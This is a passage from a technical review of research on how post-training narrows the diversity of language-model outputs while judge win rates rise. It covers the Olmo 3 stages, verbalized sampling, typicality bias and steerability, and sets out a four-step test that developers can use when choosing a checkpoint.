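The study reports win rates on five more tasks. Three are summarization sets: TL;DR, which consists of Reddit posts, and CNN/DM and XSum, which consist of news articles. Alpaca contains general instructions, and PRISM contains conversations about contested topics. On the summarization sets the anchor is the reference summary, and on the other tasks it is the base model's answer. This is what DPO did to Instruct:

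| Task | Win rate before DPO | Win rate after | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 20.0% | 95.4% | 0.223 | 0.075 |
| XSum | 52.0% | 94.4% | 0.282 | 0.083 |
| TL;DR | 72.2% | 70.4% | 0.268 | 0.202 |
| Alpaca | 48.7% | 73.9% | 0.170 | 0.120 |
| PRISM | 84.0% | 93.1% | 0.141 | 0.096 |
| Stories | 93.1% | 96.9% | 0.276 | 0.225 |

Across Think and Instruct, DPO lowered the distance between answers in all twelve cases and raised the win rate in eight. In the other four, all on summarization, the answers became less varied and the win rate also fell.

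RL was less consistent, with diversity rising in six of the twelve cases and falling in the other six. In four cases, again all on summarization, diversity and win rate rose together. On the news sets, Think's RL stage raised win rate by five to six points and recovered some of the diversity that DPO had removed. A higher win rate therefore does not always come with lower diversity, and the effect depends on the training stage.

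The losses in diversity also matter more on some tasks than on others. A news article limits what a good summary can contain, so sixteen summaries may be similar simply because they are all accurate. The loss on PRISM, which includes questions people disagree about, is more worrying. Both finished models beat the base model there more than 90 percent of the time, while the Vendi Score fell from 4.6 to 1.6. The drop could mean that a model has settled on one position or that it sets out several positions in the same way each time, and embedding distance cannot distinguish between these cases.

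### Narrowing among correct answers

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues computed what share of the fall in diversity remained among correct answers. The shares reported in their text can be compared with those calculated from their averages for the base model and the final Instruct model.

| Task | Distance among correct answers, base | The same, Instruct | Share remaining, as reported | Share from the averages |
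|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 0.333 | 0.155 | 83% | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.135 | 0.074 | 57–64% | 65% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.119 | 0.057 | 57–64% | 70% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.145 | 0.087 | 57–64% | 60% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.196 | 0.058 | 38% | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.123 | 0.091 | under 10% | 10% |

The reported range of 57 to 64 percent covers mathematics as a whole. Both sets of shares put IFEval and HumanEval at opposite extremes. Nearly all the narrowing on IFEval occurred among answers that met the constraints, while nearly all of it on HumanEval came from the loss of failed programs. The two sets disagree most on MBPP, where the averages suggest that most of the loss was among working programs. The reported shares may average over several models, which would explain some of the gap.

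The HumanEval figure needs particular caution because the base model solved few of the problems. Its accuracy is 1.6 percent in one of the study's tables and 18 percent in another. Either way, its correct programs come from a small and probably easy part of the test.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss is partly harmful and partly quality control, in proportions that depend on the task. Their results support this, and also show that removing errors does not account for most of the loss in mathematics or instruction-following, where one might most expect it to.

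For programs, the result again depends on the measure. The study scores structural diversity by comparing the syntax trees of correct programs, from 0 for two programs that share all their structure to 1 for two that share none. On MBPP, the average fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct. On HumanEval, it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53 for Think and stayed at 0.59 for Instruct. DPO raised Instruct's structural diversity to 0.78 on MBPP and 0.67 on HumanEval, but RL then undid the rise. When measured with an embedding model designed for code, Instruct's diversity fell after DPO.

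### Votes and repeated attempts

Variety is useful when a program can sample many answers and combine them. The simplest method is a majority vote, which takes the most common of the sixteen final answers. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, from 56.0 to 80.4 percent. It raised the RL-Zero models' accuracy by 22 to 26 points and Think's by 0.4 points.

Most of that contrast comes from Think's high starting accuracy, since a model that is right 93 percent of the time can gain at most 7 points. Comparing models of equal accuracy is a better test, and the study has one such pair on the algebra problems. RL-Zero's mathematics model and a version of Think that was prevented from reasoning both solved about 49 percent. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think version, whose correct answers were half as far apart.

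This supports an indirect link between variety and the benefit of voting. A vote counts only final answers, so two correct solutions by different methods count the same as two identical ones. Voting helps when the wrong answers are scattered, so that none of them outvotes the right one. Varied methods may make errors more independent, though the study did not test this.

Voting lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. This happened to every model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues argue that lost diversity amplifies the error. However, accuracy fell by 1.4 points for the base model, 1.7 for Think and only 0.1 for Instruct, so the size of the drop does not match how much diversity each model lost.

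Coverage gives stronger evidence of harm on those questions. The base model answered 28.5 percent of them correctly at least once in sixteen attempts, while Think did so on 19.3 percent. Single-attempt accuracy fell much less, from 10.0 to 8.6 percent. On geometry problems, coverage rose from 50.3 to 59.7 percent, although Think's answers had become less varied. Falling diversity is therefore a reason to measure coverage, but it does not show that coverage has fallen.

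On HumanEval, the better of two checkpoints depends on the number of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.7% | 81.2% |
| 5 | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 95.6% | 97.7% |
| 16 | 95.7% | 98.2% |

On HumanEval, Instruct overtakes Think by the fifth attempt. Karouzos and colleagues explain that Think's extra samples mostly repeat the same solutions, and Think's correct programs are also less varied on the measures designed for code. But at sixteen attempts Instruct solves 161 problems and Think solves 157, a gap that could be chance. HumanEval also overlaps with the training data, with 30 percent of the test text overlapping with Instruct's SFT data and 22 percent with Think's. On MBPP, Think led at every number of attempts. The reversal on HumanEval illustrates why pass@1 is not enough, but the evidence that Think's narrower range of solutions caused it is weak.

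### What the Olmo 3 comparison leaves open

The study's main conclusion is that the data, and not just the training method, determine where diversity disappears. Think and Instruct were trained with the same methods but lost diversity at different stages, so the methods alone cannot explain the difference. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Instruct's SFT started from a different checkpoint and trained it to answer without reasoning, and both its SFT examples and its preference pairs were different. No run changed only the number of teachers, so the advice to use more than one or two teachers is plausible but untested here.

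The checkpoints all come from only one model family at one size. Karouzos and colleagues checked the effect of the 0.6 temperature only on the base model. The study also has only one run for each line, so it can't show how much the results would vary between runs with the same recipe.

### Summaries in a teacher's style

In a January 2026 study of domain shift, Karouzos and colleagues asked how well preference tuning carries over from one kind of text to another. They put the same base model through many training recipes, which allows a more controlled look at the training data. They had human preferences for summaries of Reddit posts but wanted good summaries of news articles, for which they used no human preference labels.

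One solution is pseudo-labelling, in which a larger teacher model writes a summary of each news article, and that summary is labelled as better than the dataset's original. Karouzos and colleagues used several methods to train Llama-3.1-8B on this data. GPT-5-nano then judged the trained models' summaries against the originals.

| Training | Win rate on news articles | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
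| SFT on Reddit summaries | 36.1% | 0.46 |
| SFT, then DPO on Reddit preferences | 58.1% | 0.24 |
| SFT, then DPO on the teacher's news summaries | 78.5% | 0.07–0.08 |
| SFT, then GRPO on the teacher's news summaries | 80.2% | 0.25 |

In the first three rows, the win rate rises and diversity falls from each row to the next. KTO and ORPO, two other methods that learn from a fixed set of preferences, reached win rates of 83.0 and 82.4 percent with the teacher's summaries, and their outputs were as repetitive as DPO's.

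The last row matters most for choosing a checkpoint. GRPO, which trains the model on its own samples as scored by a reward model, won slightly more often than DPO and kept about three times as much diversity. A developer who compared only win rates would have seen little difference between the two models. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty and training on its own samples together kept the GRPO model from copying the teacher's templates, but they did not test these causes separately.

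Models that had learned from the teacher tended to repeat an easily recognizable frame in their summaries. They opened with "The article discusses", went on to what the author argues or describes, and ended with what the article recommends. They used this frame for articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football. By exact matching, it appeared in about 10 percent of these models' summaries and 10.5 percent of the teacher's, but in only about 0.2 percent of the human summaries and of those from models trained on Reddit data. Karouzos and colleagues describe the collapse as invisible to the judge because each summary reads well by itself.

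The study's design explains part of the high win rate. The training pairs favored the teacher's summaries over the originals, and a judge then chose between the model's summaries and the originals. The judge agreed with people on 62 to 80 percent of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another, but that check used answers to questions, not summaries.

The loss may be acceptable in this setting. The contradiction score was 0.88 with the teacher's data, compared with 1.05 to 1.10 for SFT that included the original news summaries. Karouzos and colleagues consider the lower score desirable because summaries of the same article should not contradict each other. They recommend pseudo-labelling for tasks that need reliability and advise against it for creative ones. Given the GRPO result, developers may not face such a sharp choice between reliability and diversity.

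### Model size and the breadth of SFT data

In May 2026, Springer and colleagues tested whether larger models keep more variety after post-training, as one might expect if they know more. They used their labels for stories that begin "Once upon a time" to compare released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The pairs covered four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and four of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion.

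The entropy of the labels rose with size among base models and fell among their instruction-tuned counterparts, so the gap was widest for the largest models. This trend held for most ways of prompting. The exception was asking Llama for several stories in one request, where entropy stayed roughly constant as size increased. The decline among instruction-tuned models agrees with NoveltyBench, where larger models in a family often gave fewer distinct answers, but NoveltyBench did not include base models.

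The pairs show the combined effect of all post-training, so they do not identify which stage was responsible. The developers may also have post-trained models of different sizes differently. The base models continued an opening line, while the post-trained models responded to an instruction. The comparison includes no win rates.

Springer and colleagues also trained three small models themselves, with SFT on the public Tülu 3 data.

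| Parameters | Entropy, base model | Entropy, after SFT | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 1.38 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 1.83 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 1.68 |

SFT alone reduced diversity at every size. Diversity fell more in the two larger models than in the smallest, but the drop did not grow steadily with size. The range of sizes is also too narrow to confirm the trend in the released models.

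Their most useful experiment for explaining the Olmo 3 results varied only the breadth of the SFT data. They drew subsets of about 200,000 stories from a collection of two million synthetic stories with known topics. One subset had 5 equally common topics, another had 14 and another had 48. They trained the 2.5-billion-parameter model on each subset and measured the topics of the stories it wrote. Training on a narrower range of topics led the model to write about a narrower range, and they found the same pattern when they varied the personas in the stories instead.

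Because the subsets were the same size, this is direct evidence that narrow SFT data can cause narrow answers. It makes the explanation of Think's large drop in diversity at SFT more credible, although having few topics is different from having few teachers. Springer and colleagues also found that models that fit the SFT data more closely wrote less varied stories, and that adding more SFT examples reduced variety further. Diversity can therefore fall while validation loss improves during SFT, just as it can while win rates rise during DPO.

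### A million poems

Sixteen answers per prompt are too few to show much about rare ones. In a much larger study, *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects to give 3,720 pairs, and had 19 language models each write a prompt for every pair. Sixteen released models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then answered all 70,680 prompts, producing about 1.13 million poems. Using many wordings of each request reduces the risk that one phrase in a prompt shapes the results.

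All sixteen models used the word "light" in more than 40 percent of their poems, and the smallest Ministral 3 model used it in 65 percent. Other wording was specific to one model family. The Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26 to 53 percent of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2 percent. Ministral models began 16.8 percent of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

Matthews and Hamilton measured concentration as the share of word occurrences that came from the most common 1 percent of words, counting each word once per poem. They calculated the same share for pairs of rhyming words and for 1,442 published poems by people.

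| Source | Top 1% of content words | Top 1% of rhyming pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen models | 46–62% | 31–50% |
| Published human poems | 25% | 12% |

The models' word choices were roughly twice as concentrated as the human poets', and the gap was larger for rhymes. The comparison favours the human poems in several ways. They are published work by many authors, their balance of forms and subjects is different, and there are far fewer of them. One percent of a large vocabulary contains more words than one percent of a small one, so the top one percent tends to account for a larger share in a bigger collection. Using random samples of 1,442 poems from each model would remove that effect.

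Each model rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words within two lines of each other and used between 9,817 and 20,077 different rhyming pairs, a variety that a small sample would miss. Larger models rhymed more words. Matthews and Hamilton therefore call the models lazy, meaning that they can produce a wide range of rhymes but rarely do.

Repetition also varied by poetic form. Two haiku by one model on the same subject shared an average of 16 percent of their content words, compared with 8 percent for two couplets. A diversity figure for "poetry" would depend heavily on which forms the developer included.

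These results don't show what post-training did, because the study didn't include base models or assess the poems' quality. The human poems show that people write with a wider vocabulary, but a base model might have its own stock phrases.

### Other studies of released models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, shows repetition across a wider set of open-ended requests, drawing on about 26,000 real user queries and more than 70 models. Models repeated themselves when they answered the same query several times, and different models also gave strikingly similar answers. Tests on a single checkpoint cannot detect this similarity between models, which affects the variety available to society as a whole.

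The same paper collected judgements from 25 people on each item. Reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well on answers where people's preferences differed, even when the answers were of comparable overall quality. A judged win rate is therefore less trustworthy on prompts where different answers might suit different people.

In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026) broke the answers of 27 models into factual claims and measured how varied the claims were. Newer models gave slightly more varied claims than older ones. But nearly all of them still gave a narrower range of claims than a basic web search, and larger models' claims tended to be less varied than those of smaller models.

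The improvement in newer models is evidence against the idea that post-training makes every generation of models less diverse. But newer models also differ in pretraining data, size and answer length, so the trend does not show that post-training now reduces diversity less. Variety in factual claims also does not guarantee variety in plots or opinions, since a model could mention more facts about a country while still telling the same story every time.

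### How directly each finding bears on win rates

The studies differ in what they can establish about a checkpoint that a developer chose by win rate.

| Kind of evidence | Comparisons | What they support |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and diversity on the same checkpoints | RLHF and SFT summaries; the Olmo 3 stages; summarization under domain shift | Diversity can fall sharply while a judge prefers the answers more often |
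| Diversity before and after training, without a win rate | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 pairs; small models with narrow or broad SFT data | Post-training, including SFT alone, can narrow a model's answers |
| Released models only | Poems; open-ended queries; factual claims | Current models repeat themselves, for reasons that may include post-training |

Only the first group bears directly on the question, and most of its evidence comes from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. It compares models at the ends of training stages or after finished runs. To choose when to stop training, a developer would need both the win rate and a diversity measure at every saved checkpoint. Yue and colleagues provide similar tracking for a mathematics run, in which pass@256 fell while pass@1 was still rising. That run used checkable answers, so it does not show when most of the variety disappears in a run measured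 by judge win rate.

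## Whether the missing answers can still be obtained

A model that writes horror all sixteen times it is asked for a story, without the prompt naming a genre, may still write a good romance when a user asks for one. In that case, training has narrowed what it writes by default. If it writes horror even when asked for a romance, it has lost the ability to write one. A diversity score computed from the prompt that names no genre is the same in both cases.

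How serious a fall in diversity is depends largely on whether the model can still produce the missing answers. If it can, a user can get them by adding a few words to the prompt, and an application can add those words to every prompt. If it can't, the developer has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

A narrow default still does some harm. Someone whose car won't start cannot ask for the answer about the flat battery, because they don't know the battery is the problem. RL also trains the model on its answers to ordinary prompts, so it will seldom reward a kind of answer the model gives only on request.

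### A four-step test

The test starts from a kind of answer that has gone missing. Suppose an earlier checkpoint wrote four romances among sixteen stories and a later one wrote none. If the later model's true share of romances were still a quarter, sixteen stories would include none only 1 percent of the time. For contested questions, a list of viewpoints supplies the kinds to look for. The developer then puts four requests to the later checkpoint:

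1. The same prompt at a higher temperature.
2. A request for several stories at once that differ from one another.
3. An explicit request for a romance.
4. A recognition question, which shows the model a romance and a horror story and asks which is the romance. The developer asks it twice, with the stories in both orders.

Only acceptable answers should count. The earlier checkpoint needs the same test, to show whether it could produce the missing kind of answer in the first place. It also helps to request a kind of answer the model still gives. If the model fails at that too, the problem is with following instructions in general.

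### What a higher temperature recovers

Raising the temperature makes every unlikely token more likely, whether it begins a plot the model rarely writes or makes no sense. Suppose one early word decides between two plots, with probabilities of 98 and 2 percent. At every other position, 20 suitable tokens share 99.9 percent of the probability equally, and 50,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 0.1 percent.

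| Temperature | Share of the rarer plot | 200-token stories with no unsuitable token |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0% | 82% |
| 1.2 | 3.8% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 6.9% | almost none |

At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, a top-p of 0.95 would exclude the unsuitable tokens, but it would also exclude the rarer plot, because the common one has more than 95 percent of the probability. At 1.5, it would keep the rarer plot but also many of the unsuitable tokens, which together hold about 12 percent of the probability at each position. A developer looking for missing answers should therefore check whether top-p removed them.

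Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem using precision and recall in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*. They prove an upper limit on both that tightens as the temperature rises and when fewer texts are acceptable. In a simplified case much like the example above, recall can rise at first with temperature, but it eventually falls below its level at temperature 1.

Their experiments mostly agree. On story writing and competitive programming, raising the temperature improved recall little or not at all before reducing it. For programs, they measured recall as pass@100 minus pass@1. If a higher temperature lowers pass@1 and this difference doesn't grow, pass@100 must have fallen too. The flat recall scores are therefore stronger evidence against high temperatures than they look.

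This result mainly concerns temperatures above 1. Below 1, raising the temperature can help a good deal. The models Yang and colleagues tested covered far more of the human answers at 1.0 than at 0.3. A developer who first measured diversity at 0.6 should repeat the measurement at 1.0 before trying anything else.

Verine and colleagues recommend training for coverage so that adjusting the temperature is more effective. One of their modified training losses raised the story recall of Olmo-1B, a small open model, from 8.9 to 12.6 percent, while precision stayed at about 81 percent. With Llama 3.2 3B, recall rose from 8.1 to 19.0 percent, but precision fell from 77 to 60 percent.

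*Control the Temperature* (2025) describes a way to limit the damage without retraining. It uses a small classifier to choose, at each token, between sampling at a high temperature and taking the most likely token. On mathematics problems, the method balanced quality and diversity better than min-p, a common rule that excludes tokens far less likely than the top one. It requires access to the model's internal states or a separate classifier, so it suits developers better than users.

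### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a well-studied version of the second step, also called verbalized sampling. It leaves the user's request unchanged and adds an instruction to give five responses, each with a probability, sampled at random from the full range of possible responses. Six calls therefore produce 30 answers. A variant asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10.

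In one example, the model must write a story that begins "Without a goodbye". Three ordinary requests produced three stories about a woman named Elara who vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced stories about a friend's farewell email, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

On poems, stories and jokes, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in embedding distance as separate plain requests. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. The standard version lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

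| Task | One answer per request | Five in a plain list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. The request for probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of Tülu 3 70B's poems after each stage of training, which is the most useful result for choosing a checkpoint. The base model's diversity was 45.4 percent. With plain requests, diversity was 20.8 percent after SFT and 10.8 percent after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 percent throughout. DPO therefore roughly halved diversity under plain requests but barely changed the diversity that verbalized sampling could obtain. Neither prompt recovered the base model's full diversity after SFT, although some of that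 diversity probably came from bad poems.

These percentages are not directly comparable. Five poems in one reply differ partly because the model can avoid repeating what it has just written, which it cannot do across separate requests.

### Later tests of the method

Later work supports asking for several answers but is less clear about the probabilities. In an appendix, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. When each model could give up to 100 answers, they covered these shares of the correct ones:

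| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, in the user's prompt | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| All answers with probabilities, in the user's prompt | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

Asking for probabilities helped one model slightly and hurt the other, so a plain list is a reasonable first choice for the four-step test. Verbalized sampling is worth adding for creative writing.

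Asking for a list of answers helps some models and hurts others. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) tests whether a model's samples follow a target distribution. Asking for ten values at a time raised the score over 100 samples by 17 points for Nemotron-3 Super 120B and by 14 points for Ministral-3 3B. Olmo 3 7B improved at both list lengths tested, while Llama-3.2-1B did worse in nearly every setting. If a missing answer still doesn't appear when a model is asked for a list, the model may be bad at long lists.

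*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) gives a case where asking for a list of answers with probabilities produced more variety than raising the temperature. When Llama-3.3-70B chose one flight destination at a time, it kept returning to a few airports at temperatures of both 0.2 and 1.0. When asked once for a distribution, it gave a much wider range. The comparison used the requested distribution as the baseline, so it doesn't show whether that range matched travellers' real choices.

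*Gacha Decoding* (October 2026) reports that verbalized sampling produced one-sentence stories until the prompt set a target of 400 words. One model also returned fewer answers than requested when the list was long, so the paper used lists of eight for that model. A developer should specify a length and count the answers returned.

Asking for a list may not recover every missing answer, even when it helps. Requesting several stories at once raised diversity in the stories Springer and colleagues collected, but it remained below the base model's. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) copies some of the pretrained layers back into the post-trained model. In three model families, this produced more correct answers to open-ended questions even when the prompt already used verbalized sampling. The pretrained weights could therefore still supply some answers that prompting alone did not recover.

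### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues designed their method around an explanation for the narrowing. Under the usual KL penalty, two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the starting model. But people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read, so raters may give the more conventional of two equally good answers a higher score. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward as

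reward = true quality + α · log p₀(y) + noise

where p₀(y) is the starting model's probability for the answer, used as a measure of how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality / β)

If α is above zero, the exponent is above 1, so among equally good answers the optimum shifts probability toward those the starting model gave more often. Suppose the starting model gives two equally good answers 60 and 40 percent of the time. With an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the more common answer rises to 94 percent. With a β of 1, it rises only to 65 percent.

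The value of 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating and tested whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each ±0.07. They measured how typical an answer was by its average log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, so the 60 to 40 example shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

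The evidence shows that typical wording correlates with higher ratings, but it does not fully separate familiarity from quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also have more typical wording. If much of α reflects clarity, some of the narrowing is an improvement.

Typicality bias also cannot be the main cause in the Tülu experiment. It acts through preference data, but SFT had already reduced the default's diversity from 45.4 to 20.8 percent before any preference tuning. DPO then reduced it by another ten points. Skobelev and colleagues note that collecting more preferences would not remove the bias, because even a perfectly estimated reward would contain it.

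### Turning off the reasoning trace

A reasoning model might repeat itself because it always plans its answer the same way. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on the Think checkpoints of Olmo 3 by starting each reply with an empty reasoning trace, so that the model answered without planning first.

Accuracy fell by 28 points on algebra and 32 on both geometry and HumanEval, more than on GSM8K. Embedding distance between answers stayed about the same after every stage of training. On IFEval it rose by 0.025, compared with a total loss of 0.153 since the base model.

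Creative writing was a small exception. Without the reasoning trace, the distance between stories rose by 0.046, about an eighth of the diversity lost since the base model, while the win rate fell by 4 points. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the reasoning step imposes a story template.

They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that changing how people use the finished model is not enough to fix it. The experiment supports the first claim for answers to a plain prompt, but it does not establish the second, because turning off the trace is only one possible change. *UnpredictaBench* found that Olmo 3 7B does benefit from requests for a list, though on a task about randomness instead of stories.

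### Training toward one side of a disagreement

The experiments so far compare a model's default answers with those a different prompt elicits. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (October 2026) tracked both during training and also tested recognition, to see whether one-sided training affects only a model's default answers or also its steerability.

They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism and comfort with uncertainty versus a preference for structure. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model toward each side, for twelve runs in total. They held out every question about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

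They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. At each saved checkpoint, they asked every question in three ways:

- With no stated perspective, to find the default.
- With an instruction to answer from one side and then, separately, from the other. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.
- With a description of one side and the question of which action matched it. A question counted as recognized only if the model was right about both sides.

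The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1 on held-out questions.

| Checkpoint | Default on the trained side | Steerable | Recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The first figure is 50 percent because each dimension has one run in each direction. After SFT, the models chose the trained side on almost every question, even when instructed to take the other. Steerability had already dropped to 27 percent after 48 of more than 1,300 updates. The results were nearly the same for work and family, topics the models had not trained on.

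The DPO runs show that a model's default can narrow while the model remains steerable. The default moved almost completely to the trained side at every KL penalty, so a developer who looked only at default answers could not have told the models apart. But steerability stayed above 80 percent at a β of 2 and fell below 25 percent at a β of 0.05.

#### How much of the ability was gone

When Dierking and colleagues had the Llama models answer in their own words instead of choosing between two options, the models lost less of their ability to take the requested side. A language model rated the answers from 1 to 7, where 7 fully expressed the requested side and 4 was neutral. When the models were told to take the untrained side, their average rating fell from 6.28 to 4.89 by update 1,314. At that point they followed both instructions on only 0.7 percent of multiple-choice questions, yet their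 written answers still leaned toward the requested side. Training had used only multiple-choice questions, so a test in the same format probably exaggerates the loss. The third step of the protocol should therefore use the format users will see.

In the free-text RLHF results, steerability fell with longer training at every KL penalty, and it ended lower with a stronger penalty (4.3 at a β of 0.1) than with a weaker one (5.4 at 0.001). This reverses the pattern in the multiple-choice tests. About a third of the answers at both settings were malformed, so the comparison is uncertain, but it gives no reason to assume that a stronger penalty protects steerability.

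#### Failed recognition

In most steering failures, the models also failed to recognize which action matched the requested side. On a smaller number of questions, they recognized the action but still did not follow the instruction. Dierking and colleagues then trained the final SFT models on recognition questions alone. This restored steerability while mostly preserving the default, as the last row of the table shows.

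That suggests a developer could recover an ability with a short extra stage of training, without undoing the earlier training. It is weaker evidence that failed recognition causes failed steering, because the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording and practice on one may help directly with the other, as Dierking and colleagues acknowledge. Before any training, the models also followed both instructions on more questions than they recognized.

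The link between steerability and recognition did not hold when the experiment was repeated on survey questions where American political groups disagree. After SFT, steerability fell from 46 to 31 percent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent. Recognition training then raised both to about 65 percent, higher than before SFT. The checkpoint from before SFT also needs the same test. Its scores here were already low, so anyone who tested only the SFT model would have blamed training for weaknesses that mostly predated it.

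Recognition training also had side effects. On average, 13 percent of free-text answers were invalid, and one of the twelve models gave valid answers only 21 percent of the time. Developers who try recognition training should check ordinary answer quality afterwards.

#### What carries over to ordinary post-training

Dierking and colleagues say that their setup does not represent deployed models, whose training combines many goals and values. No ordinary preference dataset takes the same side of a cultural question every time. They also ran each configuration only once. Their experiment shows that steerability can fall as training continues, and that looking only at the model's default behavior does not reveal the drop. It cannot show how far steerability falls when a developer chooses checkpoints by win rate. Some loss in ordinary training is likely, because they cite work by Sorensen and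 colleagues that found released instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base models.

They propose a training objective that addresses the default directly. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training penalizes departures from those shares. In theory, the optimum changes only the shares and leaves the answers within each perspective as they would be under RLHF. If RLHF alone would produce a 95 to 5 split and the target is 50 to 50, a penalty that weights the two splits equally leads to about 81 to 19. In two small trials, the method moved the shares closer to the target, but whether it preserves steerability is untested.

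### What each pattern means for a checkpoint

The four steps give the model increasing help, so the first step that produces good answers of the missing kind shows how much help those answers require.

| First step that succeeds | Likely situation | What to do with the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | The answers are only somewhat rarer | Keep it, and consider changing the release settings |
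| Several answers at once | The default is narrow | Keep it if the product can request several answers and show one at random |
| Explicit request | The default is narrow, and users must know what to ask for | Keep it for tasks where they do, but prefer a broader checkpoint for advice and contested questions |
| Recognition only | The model identifies the answer but does not produce it | Read the replies for refusals or poor writing, and repeat the request in other words |
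| None | The ability is lost, or was never there | Compare with the earlier checkpoint, and go back to it if it passes |

The second and third rows are less reassuring if the checkpoint will go on to RL, because RL will sample from the narrow default unless the developer also changes the training prompts.

When two checkpoints have similar win rates and diversity scores, explicitly requesting the missing answers is the most informative of the four steps. The DPO runs with β = 2 and β = 0.05 behaved almost the same by default, but only the β = 2 run could still give the other side when a user asked for it.

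## Losses hidden by averaging over prompts and by the judge's tastes

Suppose one fifth of the prompts in an evaluation set are requests for legal letters. A checkpoint beats the anchor on 35 percent of these and on 58 percent of the other prompts, so its overall win rate is 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 58 = 53.4 percent. A developer who sees only this figure will accept the checkpoint, although the anchor would write the better legal letter about two times in three. The overall win rate also depends on the mix of prompts. If half of users' requests were for legal letters, the same checkpoint would win 46.5 percent of the time.

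A diversity measure would probably miss this loss, since sixteen legal letters can differ from one another as much as before and all be worse. A coverage measure would detect it only if the developer had a target for that kind of prompt, such as a list of points a letter must include. The direct way to find the loss is to compute the win rate separately for each kind of prompt.

### Win rates by prompt class

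With 800 prompts, the breakdown looks like this:

| Prompts | Number | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 800 | 53.4% | 49.9–56.9% |
| Legal letters | 160 | 35% | 27.6–42.4% |
| Everything else | 640 | 58% | 54.2–61.8% |

The win rate in each class is clearly different from 50 percent, even though the overall interval includes 50 percent, which might make the checkpoint and the anchor seem equally good. Each class needs enough prompts to show such a difference. With 20 legal letters instead of 160, the interval for that class would run from 14 to 56 percent, which includes 50 percent. Diversity scores also need to be broken down by class.

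The judge's reliability can also vary between classes. Sood proposes correcting a cheap judge's verdicts with a small set of labels from a more trusted source, but warns that a single correction for all prompts can look good on average while failing on some families of prompts. A developer who checks the judge against people therefore needs some human labels in every class.

Xu and colleagues offer a score that needs no classes. It uses the distribution of a checkpoint's ratings instead of their average:

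score = P50 − a · (P50 − P20) + b · (P80 − P50)

P50 is the median rating, P20 is the rating that a fifth of the answers fall below, and P80 is the rating that a fifth exceed. The weights a and b determine how much the weak and strong answers count. Suppose two checkpoints both have a median of 7 and a P80 of 8, but one has a P20 of 6 and the other a P20 of 3. With a at 0.5 and b at 0.2, they score 6.7 and 5.2. The score doesn't identify which prompts got weak answers, and it wouldn't change if only the worst tenth of the answers became worse.

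### False alarms with many classes

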